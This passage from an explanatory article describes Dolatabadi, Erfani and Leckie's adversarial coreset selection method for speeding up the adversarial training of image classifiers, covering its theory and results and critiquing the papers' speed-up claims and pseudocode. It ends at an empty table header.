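# Christopher Leckie's work on efficient adversarial training with coreset selection

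## Why is adversarial training slow, and what did the Melbourne papers propose?

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that the model misclassifies them. It is among the most effective defences known, but it takes many times more computation than ordinary training. In *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021), Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie proposed reducing this computation by training on a coreset, a weighted subset of the images, and reselecting it every few epochs (passes through the training data). All three authors work in computing at the University of Melbourne.

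### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

The alteration can be too small to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and GoogLeNet, a strong classifier at the time, labeled it a gibbon. They explained this using a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $m$, moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by $\varepsilon mn$. The small changes add up because an image has thousands of pixel values and every change raises the total. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work on them. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one of their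 networks misclassified 89.4% of the images they had altered. When they trained the same kind of network on altered images as well, it misclassified 17.9%.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the task in the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

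Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is an image with the correct label $y$, and $L$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is. The inner part searches the set $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted alterations for the $\delta$ that maximizes the loss. The outer part adjusts the weights to make that worst-case loss small. If the inner search found the maximum, and training drove that loss close to zero, no permitted alteration could change the model's answer.

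No practical search gives that assurance, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the peaks it reached had very similar heights. They took this as evidence that attacks relying only on gradients will not find much worse alterations. The evidence is good, but it does not rule out a rare, much higher peak.

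The set $\mathcal{S}$ needs a limit, because otherwise the attacker could replace the whole image. An ℓ∞ bound limits the largest change to any one pixel value. The usual bound on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, so each value can change by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. An ℓ2 bound limits the Euclidean size of the whole change, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. Dolatabadi and colleagues use an ℓ2 bound of 80/255 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Under that bound, one value could change by 80 if the others did not change, or all 3,072 values in an image could change by about 1.4 each.

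### The attacks and the training objectives

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the cheapest way to do the inner search. It computes once how the loss responds to each pixel value, then moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

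Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. After every step a projection, written $\Pi$, pulls the image back inside the bound:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Despite its name, the method increases the loss here. This is the ℓ∞ form. Under an ℓ2 bound, each step is the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.

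TRADES changes the objective as well as the search. It keeps the ordinary loss on the unaltered image and adds a penalty for any change in the prediction under attack:

$$L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\tilde{x}} L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here, $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output, $\tilde{x}$ is the altered image and $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the penalty heavier, which favours robustness over performance on ordinary images.

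Perceptual adversarial training returns to the min-max form but replaces the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit with a limit on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity that compares two images by their features inside a neural network. The reasoning is that the older limits cover only a small part of the images that look like the original. Dolatabadi and colleagues use the term "adversarial training" for every method described here, though some writers reserve it for the method of Mądry and colleagues. Their proposal relies on the fact that all these methods build new adversarial examples throughout training.

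The resulting model is measured by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The choice of attack matters a great deal because a weak one makes a fragile model look robust. For models trained with TRADES or under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 bounds, Dolatabadi and colleagues test with a PGD attack that uses 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

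### Counting the cost

The natural unit of computation for training is the forward-backward pass, which runs an image through the network and then computes gradients back through it. Ordinary training needs one pass per image per epoch. Adversarial training with a 10-step PGD attack needs about 11, ten to build the adversarial example and one to update the weights.

In one of their main experiments, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for 120 epochs with a 10-step attack. Ordinary training would take 120 × 50,000 = 6 million passes, and the attack steps raise that to about 66 million. Reusing stored adversarial examples would not solve the problem, because each one depends on the model's weights when it was made, and training keeps changing them.

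In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) ran the public code of Mądry and colleagues on their own hardware with a 7-step attack. They needed about 83 hours to train one model on CIFAR-10, a small dataset by modern standards. Developers also usually have to train a network more than once to try out different settings.

The total number of passes in adversarial training is epochs times images times passes per image. Much of the early work on speeding up training tried to reduce the passes per image.

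### Fast adversarial training

When Dolatabadi and colleagues began, the method to beat was fast adversarial training, which Wong and colleagues had published in 2020. It replaces the multi-step attack with a single FGSM step from a random starting point:

1. Draw a random alteration, with each pixel's change anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
2. Take one FGSM step from there. Wong and colleagues recommend a step of 1.25$\varepsilon$.
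3. Clip the result back inside the bound.
4. Update the weights on the altered image.

That makes two passes per image, so the 66 million passes in the example above become 12 million. Wong and colleagues also borrowed two general techniques for faster training: lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls once over the whole run. Together, these changes cut the training time for a CIFAR-10 model with 45% robust accuracy to six minutes.

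The result was surprising because researchers had long dismissed FGSM as too weak to train against. Wong and colleagues attributed much of its bad reputation to catastrophic overfitting, their name for a failure in which robust accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to zero during training. Starting the attack from the unaltered image or using too large a step can cause this failure.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, observed the failure when they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM, without the random start. Around epoch 23, its accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy against FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so testing with FGSM alone would have made the model look much better.

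This happens because FGSM takes a single step, which is guaranteed to find the worst alteration only if the loss is linear inside the bound, meaning that the gradient is the same everywhere there. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby, and found that the agreement between the two collapsed at the same time as the robust accuracy. Once the loss surface bends that sharply, the single step no longer lands where the loss is high, so the model can do well on its training examples and still be defenceless against a more careful search.

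Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that the random start does less than Wong and colleagues had supposed. They showed that it shortens the average alteration, which makes the linear approximation more accurate, whereas Wong and colleagues thought it helped by making the adversarial examples more varied. Plain FGSM with no random start and its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 reached 45.35% robust accuracy, against 45.60% with the random start. Both runs stopped training before any collapse. With the recommended step size, the random start works up to a bound of 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy is zero.

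Catastrophic overfitting is the first of two complaints that Dolatabadi and colleagues make about fast adversarial training. The complaint is fair but not decisive, because the method works at the usual bound of 8/255 with suitable settings, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion supplied a remedy for larger bounds called GradAlign, an extra training penalty that keeps nearby gradients aligned. However, the survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists catastrophic overfitting among the field's four major challenges, along with time efficiency.

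The other complaint, which Dolatabadi and colleagues call more fundamental, is that fast adversarial training and its variants work only for ℓ∞ bounds. Moving every pixel by the same amount is the best single step when the limit applies to each pixel separately, but not under a different limit. For ℓ2, this looks easy to fix by taking a single step along the gradient instead, so the complaint applies more to the published methods than to one-step attacks in general. The complaint is stronger for perceptual adversarial training, where even staying within the bound requires a neural network to measure the distance.

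### Shrinking the training set instead

Dolatabadi and colleagues kept the attack unchanged and tried to use fewer training images. They asked whether some images matter more than others for robustness, so that a model could learn from those alone without losing clean or robust accuracy.

Training starts on the full dataset. After this warm start, a selection step runs every few epochs. It generates adversarial examples for all the images and picks a weighted subset whose combined gradient approximates that of the full dataset. Adversarial training then continues on only this subset until the next selection, with the same attack and objective. The method does not depend on an ℓ∞ bound, so it can be used with TRADES, ℓ2 training and perceptual adversarial training. It can also be combined with fast adversarial training, because the two methods save computation in different ways.

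The authors report training two to three times faster, with a slight loss of accuracy. In theory, fast adversarial training saves more, because it cuts the passes per image from 11 to two, a more than fivefold reduction, while keeping half the images can at best halve the work. The case for coreset selection therefore depends heavily on how widely it applies.

Dolatabadi and colleagues give two practical reasons for wanting such a method. First, they write that weakness to adversarial attacks keeps neural networks from being widely used in safety-critical applications such as autonomous driving and medical diagnosis. Second, the cost of computing and its environmental impact grow with large datasets and with repeated training runs to tune the settings.

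### From conference paper to journal article

The first paper, by Hadi Dolatabadi, Sarah Erfani and Christopher Leckie, went up on the preprint server arXiv in December 2021 and appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) in 2022. Dolatabadi, the first author, was then a student at Melbourne. The three posted an extended version, *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, in September 2022. The *International Journal of Computer Vision* accepted it in July 2023 and published it online on 14 August.

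The method is essentially the same in both papers. The main theoretical addition is a convergence theorem, which shows that the more closely a subset's gradient matches the full gradient, the closer training on that subset can get to the best possible loss. The theorem holds for idealised, convex losses.

The journal version also has harder experiments. The ECCV paper used two standard networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10, SVHN and a 12-class portion of the ImageNet photograph collection. For the journal, Dolatabadi and colleagues added WideResNet-28-10, a much larger network, and ImageNet-100, a portion of ImageNet with 100 classes. They also halved the number of epochs, both for full adversarial training and for their own method, to see whether selection still saved time when training was already short. Finally, they compared choosing a new subset every epoch, every five epochs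 and every ten.

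## How does the method choose which training data to keep?

Adversarial coreset selection looks for a few images that, when suitably weighted, have the same total loss gradient as the whole training set. Gradient descent uses the training data only to compute this gradient, so training on those images would change the model's parameters in the same way as training on the full set.

### The selection problem

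Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on image $i$ with respect to the model's weights, $V$ the full training set and $C$ the coreset. Dolatabadi and colleagues look for the coreset, and a weight $\gamma_j$ for each image in it, that minimise the gradient error:

$$\Big\|\sum_{i\in V} g_i-\sum_{j\in C}\gamma_j\, g_j\Big\|$$

The weights $\gamma_j$ let one image count for several. Without them, the gradients of half the images would typically add up to about half the total.

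Finding the best coreset is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method always succeeds. Trying every option is infeasible because the number of ways to choose 25,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images has about 15,000 digits. Dolatabadi and colleagues therefore use greedy algorithms, which add one item at a time and never remove one. They took two from earlier work on ordinary training: CRAIG (Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec, 2020) and GradMatch (Killamsetty and colleagues, 2021).

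CRAIG picks representatives. Each image in the training set goes to the coreset image with the most similar gradient, and a representative's weight is the number of images it stands for, itself included. By the triangle inequality, the gradient error is then at most

$$\sum_{i\in V}\min_{j\in C}\|g_i-g_j\|$$

At each step CRAIG adds the image that lowers this sum the most. A new representative helps less when the coreset already has many, a property called submodularity. Greedy search does well on problems of this kind. The drawback is that CRAIG minimises an upper limit on the error and does not account for errors in opposite directions cancelling out.

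GradMatch reduces the error directly, using a signal-processing technique called orthogonal matching pursuit. It starts with the total gradient as the remainder and picks the image whose gradient has the largest inner product with it. It then refits the weights of all the images chosen so far, computes the new remainder and repeats. A penalty on the squared size of the weights discourages extreme values.

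### A worked example

Suppose there are four images with gradients $g_1=(1,0)$, $g_2=(0.8,0.2)$, $g_3=(0,1)$ and $g_4=(0.2,0.9)$. They add up to $(2.0,2.1)$, and the coreset has room for two.

CRAIG first picks the image that would do best as the only representative. This is the image with gradient $g_2$, whose distances to the other three gradients add up to 2.34, just below 2.35 for $g_4$. Adding either $g_3$ or $g_4$ then cuts the sum to 0.51, while adding $g_1$ cuts it only to 2.05. If CRAIG breaks the tie by picking $g_4$, each representative stands for two images, and $2g_2+2g_4=(2.0,2.2)$, an error of 0.1. Picking $g_3$ instead would give $(1.6,2.4)$, an error of 0.5. CRAIG could pick either pair, because its upper limit on the error is 0.51 for both.

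Without its penalty, GradMatch first picks the gradient with the largest inner product with the total, which is $g_4$ at 2.29. The best weight for $g_4$ alone is 2.69, which leaves a remainder of $(1.46,-0.32)$. GradMatch then adds $g_1$, which best matches that remainder. Refitting both weights gives 2.33 for $g_4$ and 1.53 for $g_1$, and the weighted sum equals the total exactly.

| Choice | Weights | Weighted total | Error |
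|---|---|---|---|
| CRAIG: $g_2$, $g_4$ | 2, 2 | (2.0, 2.2) | 0.1 |
| CRAIG, other side of the tie: $g_2$, $g_3$ | 2, 2 | (1.6, 2.4) | 0.5 |
| GradMatch: $g_4$, $g_1$ | 2.33, 1.53 | (2.0, 2.1) | 0 |
| Arbitrary pair: $g_1$, $g_2$ | 2, 2 | (3.6, 0.4) | 2.33 |

The error of zero makes GradMatch look better than it is. In two dimensions, any two gradients that point along different lines can match any total if their weights can take any value. Even $g_1$ and $g_2$ could match it, with weights of −6.4 and 10.5, but the negative weight would train the model to do worse on the first image. The penalty discourages such solutions. A real network's gradient has millions of entries, so a perfect match isn't possible anyway.

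### From ordinary to adversarial gradients

In ordinary training, backpropagation gives $g_i$ directly. In adversarial training, the loss on an image is the result of a search for the worst alteration:

$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

When the weights $\theta$ change, the worst alteration may change too, so it is not obvious how to differentiate $\phi$. Danskin's theorem, which Dolatabadi and colleagues cite from a 1967 book on max-min problems and weapons allocation, gives the answer. Suppose that the loss has a gradient in $\theta$ that varies continuously with both $\theta$ and $\delta$, and that a single alteration $\delta^*$ attains the maximum. Then

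$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)$$

The method finds the worst alteration, $\delta^*$, holds it fixed and takes the ordinary gradient there. Any movement of $\delta^*$ can be ignored because a small shift away from a maximum hardly changes the loss.

Adversarial coreset selection needs only one extra step, attacking every image before computing the gradients. CRAIG and GradMatch then run unchanged. Dolatabadi and colleagues designed it this way so that better greedy algorithms could replace these two later.

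TRADES takes slightly more work. Its penalty compares the prediction on the altered image with the prediction on the original, and both depend on the model's weights. The gradient therefore has three terms:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}),\overline{f_\theta(x)}\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{CE}}\big(\overline{f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}})},f_\theta(x)\big)$$

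The bar marks an output that the calculation treats as a constant. The first term is the ordinary gradient. Descending along the second pulls the altered image's prediction towards the original's, and descending along the third pulls the original's prediction towards the altered image's.

### Does the theorem apply to neural networks?

Dolatabadi and colleagues concede that the method's mathematical conditions may not strictly hold. One problem is that many networks use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its gradient jumps at zero. They consider it a bigger problem that nobody can find the exact worst alteration for a deep network, so they use whatever adversarial example the attack finds instead. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges the same problem for adversarial training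 generally, and adds that it seems to work well in practice.

How much this matters depends on how good the attack is. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, warn that the update can be misleading if the search stops far short of the maximum, and that people usually do stop it early. In one of their main experiments, ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10, Dolatabadi and colleagues train against a 10-step attack but select the coreset with a 1-step attack. The listed step size is 1.25/255 and the bound is 8/255, so one step covers less than a sixth of the permitted distance. This speeds up selection, but the gradients it matches may differ a good deal from those used in training. For TRADES, ℓ2 and perceptual training, they use 10 steps for both.

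Even with a perfect attack, a training step can also fail to reduce the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this can happen when several alterations tie for worst. Their result contradicts a corollary that Mądry and colleagues derived from Danskin's theorem, which says that stepping against the gradient at any worst alteration lowers the worst-case loss, provided the gradient is not zero.

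In the lecture *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher gives a counterexample with one weight $\theta$, one alteration $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and loss $\theta\delta$. The worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta=0$, all values of $\delta$ tie with a loss of zero. If we pick $\delta=1$, the gradient is 1, and following the corollary means lowering $\theta$. But $|\theta|$ rises in both directions from zero, so even the smallest step increases the worst-case loss.

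Cevher, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, presents evidence that the worst alteration of an image is typically not unique. Attacks on the same image from different starting points end up at clearly different alterations with similarly high losses. These are near-ties rather than exact ties. The corollary still holds for a near-tie if the step is small enough, though it may have to be very small.

Latorre and colleagues proposed a replacement called Danskin's Descent Direction. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, it takes several adversarial examples for the same inputs and looks for the combination of their gradients that best approximates the direction of steepest descent. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that it raised robustness faster early in training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (which rescales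 a layer's values). PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, and they write that current theory cannot explain why. Dolatabadi and colleagues train standard ResNets, which use both ReLU and batch normalisation.

These results are a bigger problem for the theory of adversarial training than for coreset selection, because full adversarial training follows the same imperfect gradients. The method only needs to approximate full training, and a coreset that matches those gradients will do so whether or not they are the true gradients of the worst-case loss. The more direct concern is the mismatch between the 1-step attack used for selection and the 10-step attack used for training.

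### The algorithm

In the ℓ∞ experiment on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, which has a schedule of 120 epochs and a coreset of half the data, Dolatabadi and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run full adversarial training for 36 epochs, as a warm start.
2. Split the training set into batches of 20 images, attack all the images and compute the gradients.
3. Use CRAIG or GradMatch to choose batches and weights until the coreset is full.
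4. Run adversarial training on the coreset, multiplying each loss by its weight and building new adversarial examples with the 10-step attack.
5. Repeat the selection every 20 epochs, because the gradients change as the model does.

The selection step uses two shortcuts from earlier work on coresets. The first is to compute gradients for only the network's last layer, which takes about as much computation as running the images forward through the network. This also makes comparisons much faster, since the vectors no longer have millions of entries. The second is to select whole batches, which reduces the number of candidates from 50,000 to 2,500. For CRAIG, which compares candidates in pairs, that cuts the number of comparisons from about 1.25 billion to about 3 million. However, selecting batches is less precise, because a useless image is kept if the rest of its batch is good.

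Running the full 10-step attack on every image to select a coreset takes nearly as much computation as one epoch of full adversarial training, so choosing a new coreset every epoch would cancel much of the saving. A 1-step attack takes about a tenth as much computation.

The pseudocode is unclear about what happens between the warm start and the first selection. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the warm start ends at epoch 36, but the conditions for selection first hold at epoch 80. For the epochs in between, the pseudocode has only the word "Continue". This could mean training on the current data, which is still the full training set, or skipping to the next epoch. Read literally as a programming instruction, "Continue" would also skip most epochs after the first selection, which contradicts the text's description of the method.

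The training times that Dolatabadi and colleagues report for ResNet-18 help to show which reading is correct. The table below lists them next to the work that each reading implies, which is given as a share of full adversarial training and excludes selection.

| Epochs between warm start and first selection | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | SVHN, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Train on all the data | 83% | 76% |
| Train on a coreset straight away | 65% | 43% |
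| Do not train | 47% | 29% |
| Reported time | 51% | 32–33% |

Only the third reading fits. The formula for the length of the warm start also supports it, since 36 epochs on all the data take as much computation as 72 epochs on half of it. The schedule seems to count the warm start as 72 epochs and continue from there. If so, the CIFAR-10 model does not train for 43 of its 120 nominal epochs, and much of the time saved comes from running fewer epochs.

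A smaller discrepancy involves the weights. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe weighted training in both the conference and journal papers, but only the journal pseudocode includes the weights in the update step.

### The convergence theorem

The journal paper's convergence theorem extends a result by Killamsetty and colleagues to adversarial training. It concerns gradient descent that uses a coreset's weighted gradient at each step, and it assumes that the loss is convex in the model's weights, so that every local minimum is also a global one. With a suitable constant learning rate, Dolatabadi and colleagues show that

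$$L_{\text{best}}-L_{\text{min}}\;\le\;\frac{\Delta\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}+\Delta\,\bar{\Gamma}$$

The loss here is the worst-case loss summed over the whole training set. The left side is the gap between $L_{\text{best}}$, the lowest loss reached in $T$ steps, and $L_{\text{min}}$, the lowest possible loss, which occurs at the best possible weights $\theta^*$. $\Delta$ is an upper limit on the distance between $\theta^*$ and the model's weights $\theta_t$ at any step $t$. $\sigma$ is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the loss on one image can change as the weights change. $\Gamma_t$ is the gradient error at step $t$, which selection tries to minimise, and $\bar{\Gamma}$ is its average over the $T$ steps.

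Dolatabadi and colleagues call the first term irreducible noise, presumably because selection cannot affect it, but it halves when the number of training steps quadruples. The second term is $\Delta$ times the average gradient error, and longer training does not remove it. If $\Delta$ is 10 and the error averages 0.1, the upper bound on the gap to the best loss never falls below 1.

The proof tracks the squared distance from $\theta_t$ to $\theta^*$:

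1. Expand the squared distance after one update. This relates its change to the coreset gradient and the learning rate $\alpha$.
2. Replace the coreset gradient with the full gradient plus an error. The error contributes at most $\Gamma_t\Delta$.
3. Add up all $T$ steps. The intermediate distances cancel, and dividing by $T$ leaves $\frac{\Delta^2}{2\alpha T}+\frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{2}$ plus the average error times $\Delta$.
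4. Use convexity to turn the result into a limit on the loss, and choose $\alpha=\Delta/(\sigma\sqrt{T})$, which makes the first two terms as small as possible.

The proof applies to the worst-case loss used in adversarial training because maximisation preserves the properties the proof relies on. The maximum of convex functions is convex, and the maximum of functions with Lipschitz constant $\sigma$ has the same constant.

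A second result covers strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as fast as some quadratic. For these losses, the first term shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$, and errors late in training have more weight than early errors.

Deep networks are not convex, which Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge by calling the setting idealistic. The theorem is therefore a reason to try gradient matching, but it guarantees nothing about a ResNet. It also holds for any coreset, including a random one, and does not bound $\Gamma_t$ for the coreset that CRAIG or GradMatch selects.

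The proof's scaling is also inconsistent. To limit the size of the coreset gradient, it assumes that the coreset weights add up to 1. But the selection objective matches a sum over all $n$ images, and CRAIG's weights always add up to $n$. In the worked example, no weighted average of the four gradients can be longer than 1, while the total has length 2.9, so weights that add up to 1 would leave an error of at least 1.9. Dividing the full loss by $n$ as well fixes the first result. In the second result, the same change removes a factor of $n$ that had made the limit look tighter.

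The proof also assumes that the worst-case loss is differentiable, which requires a single worst alteration for each image. This assumption is less of a problem than the counterexample from Latorre and colleagues might suggest. For a convex loss, the gradient at any exact worst alteration is a subgradient (the slope of a line that touches the function from below), and the first result still holds with subgradients. Individual steps may still raise the loss, but the theorem only limits the loss at the best point reached.

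Staleness is harder to fix because the theorem includes the gradient error at every step, while the algorithm minimises that error only when it selects a new coreset, and then only for the last layer. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the model goes through thousands of updates between selections, and the theorem does not limit how far the error can grow during them.

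## How much time does it save, and how much accuracy does it lose?

Training on half of CIFAR-10 with adversarial coreset selection takes about half as long as full adversarial training. Clean accuracy usually drops by two to three points, while robust accuracy rises or falls by up to four points. Dolatabadi and colleagues published these results in 2022 and 2023.

### The main results

For each combination of network, dataset and objective, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained one model on all the data and one with each selection algorithm, CRAIG and GradMatch. They kept everything else the same, including the learning rate, number of epochs and attack, which is a sensible way to isolate the effect of selection. They add that their method would probably do better with settings tuned for it. That may be so, but full training might do better with other settings too.

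The coresets held 50% of the data for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 and 30% for SVHN, sizes chosen to balance accuracy against time. The 50-step PGD test used bounds of 8/255 (ℓ∞) on CIFAR-10, 80/255 (ℓ2) on SVHN and 4/255 (ℓ∞) on ImageNet-100, so robust accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to robust accuracy on another.

The table compares full training with GradMatch. Each pair of numbers gives full training first.

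| Network and data | Objective | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Minutes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 85.41 → 83.07 | 44.19 → 41.52 | 344 → 179 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ PGD | 83.14 → 80.67 | 41.39 → 45.23 | 293 → 148 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | ℓ2 PGD | 95.32 → 95.57 | 53.02 → 50.41 | 389 → 126 | 3.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 86.75 → 84.54 | 45.08 → 47.83 | 2,060 → 1,032 | 2.0 |
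| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ PGD | 86.25 → 83.47 | 45.49 → 42.16 | 2,713 → 1,364 | 2.0 |
| WideResNet-28-10, SVHN | ℓ2 PGD | 95.77 → 96.06 | 45.25 → 45.47 | 2,714 → 874 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | TRADES | 59.92 → 56.48 | 23.74 → 21.92 | 2,366 → 1,360 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet-100 | ℓ∞ PGD | 67.10 → 65.18 | 40.52 → 40.72 | 855 → 404 | 2.1 |

CRAIG took about the same time in every case, and its accuracy was usually within a point of GradMatch's.

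### Is it two to three times faster?

Both papers claim a speed-up of two to three times. Training is about twice as fast when the coreset holds half the data. With the larger network, for example, ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10 drops from 45 hours to 23. The speed-up reaches three times only on SVHN, where the coreset holds 30% of the images.

The speed-up therefore depends mostly on how much data the user keeps. A smaller coreset would also have given a larger speed-up on CIFAR-10, but with lower accuracy. Training time closely follows the share of data kept despite the warm start on the full dataset, probably because of the gap in the schedule after the warm start.

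Both papers overstate how often coreset selection cuts training time by more than a factor of two. The conference paper claims this for ResNet-18 "in all cases", but its own times for the two CIFAR-10 experiments give reductions of 1.9 and just under 2.0. The journal version changes the claim to "in most cases", but only seven of the 16 coreset runs meet it. Several others fall just short, while TRADES on ImageNet-100 falls clearly short, at about 1.7. Dolatabadi and colleagues don't explain that result, and selection seems to take too little time to account for it, since it happens only every 15 epochs and uses a 1-step attack.

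The absolute times come from single NVIDIA V100 and A100 processors and would differ on other machines. The ratios should carry over better.

### Is the loss of accuracy slight?

With GradMatch, clean accuracy falls by 1.9 to 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10, this means 15% to 20% more mistakes on ordinary images. That is a fair amount to lose in a model that someone trains once and uses for years, but it matters less in trial runs to compare settings.

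On SVHN, by contrast, clean accuracy rises slightly even though the coreset is smaller. Models classify more than 95% of its unaltered test images correctly, so it is probably an easier dataset from which more training images can be dropped.

Robust accuracy rises in four rows of the table and falls in the other four. Overtraining in the full runs may explain some of the rises, and chance may explain others, though it is hard to tell how many. The ResNet-18 figures are averages over five runs, but the tables don't show how much the runs varied, and the journal's main table doesn't indicate whether the figures for the larger networks are averages.

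One comparison suggests that the results are quite noisy. When WideResNet-28-10 was trained with TRADES, robust accuracy was 43.79% with CRAIG, 45.08% with full training and 47.83% with GradMatch. CRAIG and GradMatch were approximating the same kind of gradient with the same amount of data, and they differed by less than 0.1 points on the smaller network. Unless GradMatch has an advantage specific to this network, differences of a point or two in the table mean little.

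### Changing the method's settings

Dolatabadi and colleagues also varied the method's settings. Using TRADES on CIFAR-10, they shrank the coreset in steps from 50% of the data to 10%. Training became faster, but both clean and robust errors increased. Both algorithms performed best when they combined a warm start with the selection of whole batches.

The length of the warm start mattered less. With the coreset fixed at 50%, a longer warm start generally helped, but not by much, and it takes more time.

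Coresets become outdated between selections, so Leckie and his colleagues tested how often to choose a new one. They trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ adversarial training, using half the usual number of epochs.

| New coreset every | Minutes (CRAIG) | Speed-up (CRAIG) | Robust accuracy, CRAIG (%) | Robust accuracy, GradMatch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 576 | 1.77 | 50.06 | 49.77 |
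| 5 epochs | 523 | 1.96 | 50.25 | 49.12 |
| 10 epochs | 517 | 1.98 | 48.90 | 48.98 |

Full training took 1,024 minutes and reached 48.86%. With CRAIG, renewing the coreset every epoch instead of every ten adds only 11% to the training time, because selection uses the fast 1-step attack. Renewing it every five epochs looks like the best compromise, since with CRAIG this takes six minutes longer than every ten and raises robust accuracy by 1.35 points. The gain is small enough to be partly noise, but its direction is consistent with the theorem. The main CIFAR-10 and SVHN experiments renewed the coreset only every 20 epochs, so more frequent renewal may have improved their accuracy.

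In each epoch, the last variation trains the model on adversarial examples of the coreset images and on unaltered copies of all the others, which would otherwise be discarded. The results for ResNet-18 with ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradMatch coreset only | 80.67 | 45.23 | 148 |
| GradMatch coreset plus unaltered images | 84.31 | 40.05 | 153 |
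| Full adversarial training | 83.14 | 41.39 | 293 |

Adding the unaltered images raises clean accuracy by 3.6 points and lowers robust accuracy by 5.2. The same happens with CRAIG. Dolatabadi and colleagues treat this as an example of the known trade-off between the two kinds of accuracy. The extra images add only five minutes, because they need no attack steps, and the mixed model comes close to full training on both measures in roughly half the time. This version of the method may be better for someone who cares most about clean accuracy.

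### Perceptual training

Perceptual adversarial training is a test of how widely the method applies. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with a fast version of the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, which replaces the limit on LPIPS distance with a penalty in the attack's objective. They used coresets containing 40% of CIFAR-10 and 50% of ImageNet-12, a 12-class subset of ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, CRAIG cut training time from 1,683 minutes to 767, a speed-up of 2.2 times. Training on 40% of the data would ideally give a speed-up of 2.5 times, but selection takes longer here because it runs the full 10-step attack on every image. Clean accuracy fell from 86.02% to 83.21%. On ImageNet-12, training time fell from 5,613 minutes to 2,817, and clean accuracy fell from 91.22% to 86.99%, which means nearly 50% more mistakes on clean images.

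They then tested the models with attacks not used in training. On ImageNet-12, the average accuracy against these unseen attacks barely changed, from 53.23% to 53.05% with CRAIG, but accuracy against individual attacks changed more.

| Attack on ImageNet-12 | Full training (%) | CRAIG (%) | GradMatch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
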